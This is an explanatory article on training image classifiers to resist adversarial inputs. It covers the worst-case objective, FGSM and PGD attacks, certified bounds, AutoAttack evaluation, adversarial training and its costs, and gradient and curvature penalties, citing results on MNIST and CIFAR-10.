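# Training neural networks to resist adversarial inputs: modified losses, regularisation and the optimisation problems behind them

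## Adversarial inputs and the worst-case training objective

An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer. The pattern was no stronger at any point than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reprints the picture, showing that the label changes from "panda" to "gibbon" although a person sees a panda in both versions.

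The problem of adversarial inputs is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work on spam filters in the mid-2000s, when researchers showed that small edits to a message could get it past a linear filter. Since 2014, most research has concerned neural networks that classify images. One family of defences changes the quantity that the network minimises during training. These defences all start from the same optimisation problem, which nobody can solve exactly for a deep network of realistic size.

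### What the attacker may change

A neural network classifier is a function with many adjustable weights, written θ. It takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and returns a score for each possible class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The correct class is y, and δ is the change an attacker makes to the input. The changed input x + δ is adversarial if δ is a change the attacker is allowed to make and the network's answer for x + δ differs from y.

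A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and how large the perturbation δ may be. Tekeste and colleagues call an attacker white-box if it has full access to the weights, and black-box if it can only send queries and see the answers. Researchers usually measure the size of δ with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries of δ. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the attacker may use.

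The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms permit quite different attacks. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes that is widely used for testing in the field, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, making 3,072 values in all. The file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change every value at once by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range, so a value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. A common ℓ2 budget on the same images is 0.5. The attacker could use all of it to move one value by half its range, or spread it evenly and move every value by about 2 levels.

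The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is a convention that remains the default in 2026, for instance in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026). Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a norm limit clearly defines the attacker's power but is not a theory of what looks similar to people. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change many pixel values by far more than 8 levels, so a result at 8/255 gives no assurance about rotations.

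### From average loss to worst-case loss

Ordinary training minimises a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It stands in for the error rate, which is flat almost everywhere and so gives no hint of which way to move the weights. The problem is then:

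minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of L(θ, x, y)

A computer attacks this by calculating the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and moving the weights a little way downhill, many times over. Nothing in the formula refers to the neighbours of x. The robust version brings them in:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

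Objectives of this form go back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used this one to put attacks and defences into a single framework. The inner problem is the attacker's task, which is to find the allowed change to the input that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer problem is to find weights that minimise the robust loss, which is this worst-case loss averaged over the data. Each weight update can change the solution to every inner problem, so an attack computed against earlier weights may be useless for finding the worst case under the current ones.

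The objective is appealing because a small enough worst-case loss at x guarantees that the network answers correctly at every point within the budget. If the worst-case cross-entropy is below log 2, about 0.69, the network gives the correct class more than half of the probability at each of these points. No allowed change can then alter its answer, even one produced by an attack that nobody has invented yet. This guarantee requires the true maximum of the loss, not just the loss at the worst δ that someone has found.

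### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the maximum has an exact formula. The two classes are y = +1 and y = −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Its margin on an example x with label y is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is correct.

A change δ adds y(w·δ) to the margin. This is a sum with one term for each input value, so the attacker can deal with the values separately: push value i by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. That costs ε|wᵢ| of margin, and over all the values:

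worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With an ℓ2 budget the deduction is ε times the ordinary length of w. (The formula lets pixel values stray outside the range from 0 to 1. Forbidding that can only weaken the attacker.)

With 3,072 inputs and weights of size 0.01, the absolute weights sum to 30.72. Multiplying by 8/255 shows that the margin falls by about 0.96, with each input contributing about 0.0003. If the same inputs moved by 8 levels in random directions, their effects would mostly cancel, and the margin would typically shift by less than 0.02. An attacker can therefore change the classification of an image with a margin of 0.9, but random noise of the same size would not change it.

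Goodfellow and colleagues thought adversarial inputs exist mainly because the damage grows with the number of input values, even when the change to each value stays small. In their test, a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) misclassified 1.6% of images when telling handwritten 3s from 7s. Under the worst change at ε = 0.25, it misclassified 99%.

Now put the worst-case margin into the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)). The robust loss on an example becomes:

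log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

Without the maximum, the problem is ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. This is a form of regularisation, the general name for terms that discourage extreme solutions. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) collects several exact equivalences of this kind from statistics. A least-squares fit with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights also solves an unpenalised problem in which an adversary may disturb the columns of the data. A penalty on the length of the weight vector corresponds to a limit on the total disturbance.

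The position of the penalty matters. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) studied a linear classifier whose loss rises linearly once the margin falls below 1. They gave the adversary one budget to share among all the training examples. If no line separates the classes perfectly, at least one example is already on the wrong side, and the adversary can do no better than use the whole budget on that example. This raises the total loss by exactly the penalty term, so minimising the worst-case loss gives the standard regularised classifier.

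The robust objective for neural networks is harsher because it gives each example its own full perturbation budget, which puts the penalty inside each example's loss. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that once the margin on an example comfortably exceeds ε‖w‖₁, its loss is close to zero and the penalty nearly vanishes, whereas a penalty added outside the loss remains however large the margin is. Robust training is therefore a form of regularisation, but a standard weight penalty cannot replace it. They successfully trained networks on handwritten digits against attacks at ε = 0.25, but a conventional penalty on the absolute weights of the first layer was already too strong with a coefficient of 0.0025, and left the error on the training set above 5%.

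Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, extended the exact solution to models that are linear in a fixed set of features, which may be complicated functions of the input. When the attacker disturbs the features by at most δ, the worst squared error is (|error| + δ‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ is the size of the fitted function. This is also an upper bound on the squared error that a corresponding set of changes to the raw input can cause. They found the inner problem generally intractable when the attacker changes the raw input directly, which is the situation with deep networks.

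### Why a deep network has no such formula

The linear solution works because the best direction in which to change each input value is the same everywhere and does not depend on the other values. A deep network alternates linear maps with simple nonlinear functions. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no ReLU's input changes sign, the network's scores are linear in the network's input, and the gradient takes the place of w. A large enough change to the network's input flips some of these signs, and a different linear function then applies, with different best directions.

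The set of allowed changes may contain an enormous number of these linear pieces. The loss has many separate peaks over the whole set, and the gradient at one peak does not show whether a higher one exists elsewhere. Finding the exact maximum is computationally hard in general.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are close to linear within the budget, because designers choose components that are easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test, in which the straight line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many of the network's linear pieces, more than lines in random directions did. This contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation in the direction where it is most needed. Yet attacks built on the assumption do work, as the next one shows, probably because a linear approximation is accurate enough to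 find a bad input, though not the worst one.

### Two ways to search

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes the linear approximation at face value:

1. Run x through the network and compute the loss.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input values, with the weights held fixed.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1.
4. Multiply by ε, add the result to x, and cut off any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1.

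The new input is x + ε·sign(∇ₓL). If the loss were linear across the whole budget, this would be the worst possible change, and it would raise the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Computing it takes one forward pass and one backward pass. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.25, this attack made an undefended network misclassify 89.4% of the images.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

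1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Calculate the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project back: any value more than ε away from the original returns to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and if time permits begin again from other random points, keeping the change with the highest loss.

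The method is called descent, although it increases the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss. For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels each with a budget of 8. These steps total 14 levels, so the search can reach the edge of the allowed set from most starting points. It takes about seven times as much computation as FGSM.

### Lower and upper bounds

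Neither procedure solves the inner problem. Each returns an allowed change, and the loss at that change is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable at x, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust there, because the search may have missed a change that would succeed.

An upper bound needs a different method, called relaxation, which computes a larger and simpler set that is certain to contain every output the allowed changes can produce. The crudest version tracks an interval for each unit, from its lowest possible value to its highest. Suppose two units both equal t, which lies between −1 and 1. Their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and returns the range from −2 to 2, which is valid but loose. If the correct class still has the highest score everywhere in the enlarged set, no allowed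 change can alter the answer, and this proof is called a certificate. If it does not, the network may still be robust and the relaxation too coarse to show it.

These bounds give two measures of a defence, which are reported alongside clean accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and certified accuracy is the share for which a certificate exists. The network's true accuracy under the worst allowed attack is at most the robust accuracy and at least the certified accuracy.

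Since measured robust accuracy depends on the attack, researchers needed a common one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. One maximises the cross-entropy. The other maximises a ratio of differences between class scores, which does not change when a network multiplies all its scores by a constant. Such scaling can shrink the cross-entropy gradient to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes.

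For 48 of 49 models, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and the difference was more than 10 points in 13 cases. AutoAttack is still a search, so it can miss adversarial examples and overestimate robust accuracy. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, one entry for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack fitted to that defence. The model in first place, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks first, has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

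Occasionally the two bounds nearly meet. Croce and Hein tested a network for handwritten digits, trained for provable guarantees, at ε = 0.3. Its certified accuracy was 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, which leaves its robustness undecided on 64 of the 10,000 test images. Its accuracy under the developers' own attack had been 96.38%.

A defence that trains on the robust objective has to replace the inner maximum with something a computer can evaluate at every step, and there are four main ways to do this. Adversarial training uses a search such as PGD to find adversarial inputs for the current weights and trains on them, so it minimises a lower bound on the maximum. Penalty methods penalise large input gradients, relying on a linear approximation that is accurate only while the loss is nearly linear within the perturbation budget. Other methods change the loss itself,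 on the view that cross-entropy is a poor proxy for errors under attack. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the maximum, but much of the training may go towards guarding against outputs that no real input could produce.

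## Training on the worst inputs that a search can find

The first versions of adversarial training used a one-step search. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on FGSM inputs in 2014, and a year later Shaham, Yamada and Negahban derived a similar procedure from the worst-case objective. The inner problem, finding the worst input, looked too hard to tackle with more than a single linear step. Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017 that this difficulty matters less than it seems. In their experiments, a modest number of gradient steps reached a loss about as high as any gradient-based search could reach, which they thought good enough to train on. In a talk, *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, they said that anyone who can reliably attack a network can also reliably defend it.

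### One training step

For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels, their training step goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Shift every value of every image by a random amount between −8 and +8 levels.
3. Run seven PGD steps of 2 levels each, with the weights fixed.
4. Feed the resulting images to the network with their original labels, calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights.
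5. Discard the attacked images, since the weights have now changed, and go on to the next batch.

Suppose one value in an image is 100 and the random shift takes it to 103. If the gradient at that value stays positive, the next steps take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection returns it to 108, the edge of the budget. It stays there unless the gradient's sign flips, which may well happen because the other values are changing at the same time and the network is not linear.

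Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times within one update, because each image gets a new random start whenever it comes up again. Zhao and colleagues generalise the step so that the attack may maximise a different loss from the one used for the update, or target a different network.

Step 4 relies on the assumption that gradient descent on the attacked images also lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem guarantees this only under conditions that real networks do not fully meet, but in the experiments the loss on freshly attacked training images fell steadily.

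### Many peaks of similar height

To find out how hard the inner problem is in practice, Mądry and colleagues attacked both ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. For several images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the allowed set and ran it until the loss stopped rising.

The runs ended in many different places. Two end points were typically about as far apart as two random points in the allowed set, and the changes that led to them were almost at right angles. The loss dipped along the straight line between them, so they were separate peaks, although even at the middle of the line the loss was well above that at a random point. But the peaks for each image were of similar height, with the final losses in a narrow cluster without outliers. Most runs levelled off after a few steps, at a much lower loss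 on adversarially trained networks.

If the peaks are about equally high, it hardly matters which one the search reaches, so a single run per update is enough. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that some isolated, much higher peak might still exist, but their results roughly limit how easy it could be to reach. If a fraction p of the starting points led to it, the chance of missing it in 100,000 runs would be (1 − p)^100,000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.00003. For the images they tested, then, probably fewer than 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to a much higher peak. An attacker who runs the same search with 20 restarts would almost never find such a peak, though an attacker who uses a different search might.

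### The first-order conjecture

The clustering led Mądry and colleagues to conjecture that a first-order attack, which uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will not find significantly higher peaks than PGD does. A network that resists PGD would then resist every first-order attack. They compared this with cryptography, where a cipher needs to withstand only attackers with a realistic amount of computing time. They considered first-order attacks a broad enough class to be worth defending against, since nearly all optimisation in machine learning relies on first-order methods. They expected an attacker without access to gradients to do worse than one with access. In the talk, they gave the "key caveat" that they had checked the reliability of their attacks only from the first-order perspective, and that much better attacks might exist that first-order methods cannot easily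 reach.

The argument has a gap even for first-order attacks, because runs of the same method can reach similar losses by all getting stuck at about the same level below the maximum. When Croce and Hein attacked the Mądry networks for 1,000 steps with each of seven fixed step sizes, the loss always levelled off below what their adaptive version of PGD reached, so the narrow cluster of losses is partly a product of the search method.

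Researchers can measure the shortfall exactly for very small networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes a method that gives each ReLU a yes-or-no variable for whether its input is positive. Once these variables are fixed, the network is linear, and a solver can work through the combinations, discarding most of them in large groups. Given enough time, it returns either an adversarial input or a proof that none exists.

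One of the test cases was an MNIST network with 400 ReLUs, trained against PGD at ε = 0.1. Its exact error under attack was 9.74%, and PGD found 9.03%, so PGD missed adversarial examples for 71 of the 10,000 test images. The gap between PGD and the exact error grew with ε. For a set of networks trained with provable bounds, it was 0.27 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 3.09 at ε = 0.3 and 9.76 at ε = 0.4. PGD was most likely to miss images whose smallest successful change was only just within ε. These results support the claim that PGD solves the inner problem well enough when ε is small, but the networks are tiny, and nobody can run the same check on a large one.

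### The 2017 results under later attacks

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained against 40 PGD steps of 0.01 with a budget of ε = 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. For CIFAR-10 they used the seven-step recipe above. They then attacked the finished networks with full access to the weights:

| Data | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | None | 98.8% |
| | FGSM | 95.6% |
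| | PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| | PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | None | 87.3% |
| | FGSM | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Without adversarial training, the same MNIST network scored 6.4% under FGSM, and the same CIFAR-10 network scored 3.5% under 20-step PGD. The improvement was very large, though Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". The table also qualifies their landscape study, which found peaks of similar height. On MNIST, 20 restarts lowered the network's accuracy by between two and three points, which would not happen if all peaks were equally good for the attacker. An image near the decision boundary may be classified correctly at most peaks and wrongly at a few.

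Mądry and colleagues released their networks and invited others to attack them, telling their audience, "Break our model, because we couldn't". Two years later, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, ran PGD on functions other than the usual cross-entropy and reduced the networks' accuracy to 88.36% on MNIST and 44.03% on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein measured 88.50% and 44.04% with AutoAttack. Three years of stronger attacks had lowered the MNIST result by about one point and the CIFAR-10 result by about two. These levels of robustness have since been surpassed (the leader on RobustBench scores 73.71% on CIFAR-10), but the original estimates were close to right.

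The expectation that attackers without gradients would be weaker held on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-free Square Attack left the network with 53.10% accuracy, while the best gradient attack in AutoAttack reduced it to 44.28%. On MNIST, accuracy was 88.56% under Square Attack and 90.57% under the best gradient attack. The likely reason is the MNIST network's first layer, which Mądry and colleagues had inspected. Only three of its 32 filters were active, and each had a single non-zero weight, so the layer just rescaled the pixels and set everything below a threshold to zero. Small changes to a pixel well below the threshold have no effect, which helps robustness, but the gradient there is also zero and gives a gradient attack no information about what a larger change would do. Square Attack is not a first-order method, so the MNIST result does not strictly refute the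 conjecture, but it does contradict the assumption that first-order attacks are the strongest an opponent has.

### Network size and the collapse to one class

A good search is not enough if no setting of the weights gives a low worst-case loss. An ordinary classifier has to separate points. A robust one has to separate the boxes around those points, and a boundary that passes neatly between the points may cut through many of the boxes. Mądry and colleagues therefore expected robust classification to need larger networks. On MNIST they began with a network of two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and kept doubling its size. The loss on attacked inputs went down as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times wider:

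| Network | Training inputs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unaltered | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Unaltered | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, the extra width raised clean accuracy by about eight points but robust accuracy by only two. Networks trained on one-step FGSM inputs scored 0.0% under PGD attack at either width.

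Some small networks that could learn to classify digits from unaltered images ended up giving the same answer to every input when Mądry and colleagues trained them against PGD. This can happen because ignoring the image sometimes gives a lower worst-case loss than trying to classify it. With ten equally common classes, a network that assigns each class a probability of one tenth whatever the image has a cross-entropy of log 10, about 2.30, and no attack can raise it. A network whose average worst-case loss is above 2.30 does worse on the robust objective, however accurate it is on clean images. No network can do better than 2.30 at a large enough budget, because an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey.

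Mądry and colleagues blamed the collapse on lack of capacity. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) proved that for a linear classifier with three or more classes, the best weights are all zero once the budget passes some threshold, which agrees with the capacity explanation. But in deep networks they traced the failure to the training process. No attack affects a ReLU that always outputs zero, so adversarial training tends to produce more of these dead units. In a narrow network, every unit in a layer may go dead. Later layers then receive a constant and earlier layers receive no gradient, so training cannot recover.

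Liu and colleagues also noted that researchers had obtained small robust networks by pruning large ones. Good weights for small networks therefore often exist, but training at a fixed budget fails to find them, so a collapse at one budget is weak evidence that the network is too small. Their remedy is to start with a budget of zero and raise it gradually. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, with a network that did not collapse under either method, this reduced the error under Square Attack from 19.58% to 16.78% and the clean error from 1.56% to 1.08%.

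### The cost of a k-step attack

Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. Training with a k-step attack therefore takes k + 1 passes in each direction per update, where ordinary training takes one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) and *Adversarial Training for Free!* by Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) both give this count. By it, the CIFAR-10 recipe takes 8 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the MNIST recipe takes 41 times as much.

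The true factor is somewhat lower, because backward passes differ in price. For a weight update, the backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes. An attack needs only the gradient with respect to the image, which costs about one. Measured in forward passes, the cost of an update is then:

ordinary training: 1 + 2 = 3

k-step adversarial training: 2k + 3

With seven steps, this gives 17 forward passes against 3 for ordinary training, or 5.7 times the computation. Shafahi and colleagues measured training times of 5,418 minutes against 780, a factor of 6.9. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) counts computation the same way for a ten-step attack combined with TRADES, a modified loss that compares the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and arrives at about 27 forward passes, nine times the ordinary amount. The extra computation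 is needed only during training, and the finished network classifies an image as quickly as any other of its size.

The extra computation was an inconvenience on small images, where training the CIFAR-10 network took about four days on one graphics processor. It was a barrier in 2019 on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs, for which one group used 128 processors and another 53. Shafahi and colleagues tried to remove the extra computation by using the same backward pass to compute both the gradient that updates the weights and the one that moves the perturbation. The procedure repeats several times on each batch, and training makes fewer passes through the data to keep the total work constant. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes and the network scored 46.19% under 100-step PGD, close to the 45.29% for the seven-step method. But under AutoAttack, Croce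 and Hein measured 41.47% for the faster method and 44.04% for the seven-step method.

### Still the reference point

Researchers still measure new methods against PGD training. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) calls it the usual "reference point" for robustness under first-order attacks, but objects mainly to the computation it requires. The paper's alternative attacks only a quarter of each batch, favouring images close to the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10 it scored 40.25% under 40-step PGD, against 38.02% for full PGD training. Training time fell by only 22%, from 256 minutes to 199, although 75% fewer images were attacked. The accuracy comparison also needs a stronger test, because the paper's undefended network kept 11.55% accuracy under the same attack, whereas that of Shafahi and colleagues fell to 0% under 20 steps.

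Adversarial training owes its standing mostly to how well it has held up against attack. When Croce and Hein retested defences in 2020, the most robust were variations on the Mądry recipe or networks fine-tuned with it. Several newer methods whose inventors had reported better results were clearly weaker than the original. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, names adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the three classes of defence that have proved resilient. Unlike the other two, adversarial training provides no proof of robustness, but it works with almost any network that has gradients, and it can use stronger attacks as they are invented. NIST lists its drawbacks as lower accuracy on clean inputs and the heavy computation that training requires.

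Adversarial training looks strong only in comparison with other defences. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that neural networks remain far less robust than human vision after ten years of research.

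## Penalising sensitivity to the input

Penalty methods try to avoid the slow search for attacked images. They treat robustness as local smoothness, on the view that no attack on an image can succeed if the loss hardly rises anywhere within the budget around it. They therefore add a measure of how quickly the loss rises to the training objective, and the network may never have to train on an attacked image.

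### From the worst case to a gradient penalty

For a small change δ, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces the loss with a linear function:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇ₓL(x)

The inner problem then has the same exact solution as for a linear classifier, with the gradient in place of the weights. The robust objective becomes:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖\* ]

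Here ‖·‖\* is the dual norm, which gives the largest rise per unit of budget that the attacker can get from a given gradient. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1 (the sum of absolute values), and ℓ2 is its own dual. For a gradient with 3,072 entries of size 0.01, the predicted rise is 0.28 under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 0.96 under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, as in the linear case.

Many versions of the penalty square the gradient norm. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derive the square from an attacker who has no hard limit on the perturbation δ but maximises the loss minus ‖δ‖²/(2c). If the curvature of the loss is at most K everywhere, this maximum is no higher than L + (λ/2)‖∇ₓL‖\*², with λ = c/(1 − cK). In practice, one tunes λ directly, without needing to know c or K. The bound requires cK < 1, so it does not apply if the loss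 curves too sharply.

### Differentiating a gradient

To minimise the penalty, a computer has to work out how the input gradient changes as the weights change. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun showed how to do this in 1991. They called the method double backpropagation, and wanted better accuracy on new data, not robustness:

1. Run x through the network and compute the loss.
2. Run backwards to get the gradient with respect to the input, keeping a record of every operation.
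3. Compute the norm of that gradient, multiply it by λ and add it to the loss.
4. Run backwards through the whole record, including the first backward pass, to get the gradient with respect to the weights.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested a squared ℓ2 penalty on the input gradient as a defence, using small networks and three simple image datasets. Their networks resisted FGSM images made to fool other networks, and when the perturbations were large, they did so better than networks trained on FGSM inputs. However, they seemed vulnerable to attacks that used the penalised networks' own gradients. One-step attacks transferred from another network are a weak test, and Ross and Doshi-Velez also used such attacks to choose the penalty weight λ.

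Double backpropagation is slow on large networks. Finlay and Oberman replaced it with a finite difference, which measures the slope by taking a short step h in a direction d:

‖∇ₓL‖² ≈ ( (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h )²

For an ℓ2 penalty, d is the gradient scaled to length 1. For an ℓ∞ attacker, it is the sign of the gradient divided by the square root of the number of input values. Training treats d as fixed, so an update needs one ordinary backward pass to find d and another for the weights. On CIFAR-10 networks this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. They attacked 1,000 test images with PGD and three other methods, one of which uses no gradients, and kept the best result for each image. Converted from error rates, the accuracies were:

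| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.2 |
| Seven-step PGD at 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.8 |
| Seven-step PGD at 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about five points, which is right for the network trained at 2/255. The network trained at 8/255 is almost 13 points ahead against perturbations of that size, although it loses seven points of clean accuracy.

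On ImageNet, the penalty raised training time from 20 hours to 34 on four consumer graphics processors. The penalised network's top five predictions included the correct class for 47% of images under attacks of size 2/255, but only 4% at 8/255. This poor result is partly because the network was trained with the penalty suited to ℓ2 attacks.

### What the gradient at one point leaves out

Finlay and Oberman also worked out when small gradients guarantee robustness. Let the loss be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so that the network errs when the loss reaches zero. No change within the budget succeeds if

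−L(x) ≥ ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖\* + ω(ε)

where −L(x) is the gap that the attacker has to close and ω(ε) is the largest error that the linear approximation makes within the budget.

A small gradient is therefore not enough to make a network robust. Dividing all the class scores by ten makes the gradient ten times smaller, but it shrinks the gaps between the scores by the same factor and changes none of the network's answers. Ross and Doshi-Velez found an extreme case in defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened outputs. The gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and FGSM left the images unchanged. On most of their data, the apparent robustness disappeared when the attack images came from a different network.

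The error term ω(ε) can also undo the protection. Suppose the loss along some direction is 50δ². Its gradient at δ = 0 is zero, so the penalty is zero, but at δ = 0.3 the loss reaches 4.5. Training can therefore reduce a first-order penalty by making the loss flat exactly at the training images, even if the loss becomes steep a short distance away.

The finite difference gives some protection against this. If the loss is 0.01δ + 50δ², the true slope at zero is 0.01, but a finite difference with step h = 0.01 gives 0.51. The error of 0.50 comes from the curvature, so minimising the measured slope also reduces the curvature. Finlay and Oberman count this as an advantage over computing the gradient exactly.

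In ordinary networks the linear approximation fails very close to the image. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) tested seven image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. They moved each image in random directions and recorded the distance at which the response first differed from the linear prediction by more than 10%. The median distance ranged from 0.05 to 0.31 of an 8-bit level, depending on the encoder. An FGSM change at 8/255 is at least 25 times as large. The approximation failed even sooner in the directions to which the encoders were most sensitive. These results concern features, not the loss, but they make it unlikely that the gradient of an undefended network describes its loss across a normal budget, so a gradient penalty can work only if training also makes the network more linear.

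### Penalising curvature

Adversarial training makes networks more linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured the curvature of the loss around images from CIFAR-10 and a collection of house numbers by computing the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input values. Training on attacked images for a few passes through the data sharply reduced the large eigenvalues.

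The change also shows in the attack results. At ε = 4/255, the original CIFAR-10 network was 38.0% accurate under FGSM and 0.2% accurate under 20-step PGD. After training on attacked images, it was 61.0% accurate under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. When the loss is nearly linear, FGSM's single step is almost as effective as PGD's twenty.

This seems to contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial inputs on networks being too linear. But a linear loss is harmful only if it is steep. For a given starting slope, curvature can only help the attacker, as a bound by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues makes precise. Let c be the rise in loss that causes an error, g the gradient and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. If the loss is quadratic, the smallest successful change has an ℓ2 length of at least

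(‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

When c and ‖g‖ are both 1 and the loss is linear, the attacker must make a change of length at least 1. A curvature of 4 lowers this bound to 0.5, and a curvature of 24 lowers it to 0.25. The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. In one set of measurements, the cosine between these two directions averaged 0.43 before training on attacked images and 0.90 afterwards.

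Low curvature might still have been a side effect of adversarial training and not the reason it works. To find out, they trained for low curvature directly, with a method called CURE that adds this penalty to the loss:

‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

Here z is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1. For a loss of 50δ², the gradient changes by 100h over a step of h, so the penalty is positive even where the gradient is zero. CURE tests one direction per image because each direction requires another backward pass and only a few eigenvalues are large. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) also finds that a network is vulnerable in few directions. Removing seven of the 784 directions from the adversarial perturbations eliminated about two thirds of their effect, although the paper deals only with small ℓ2 budgets.

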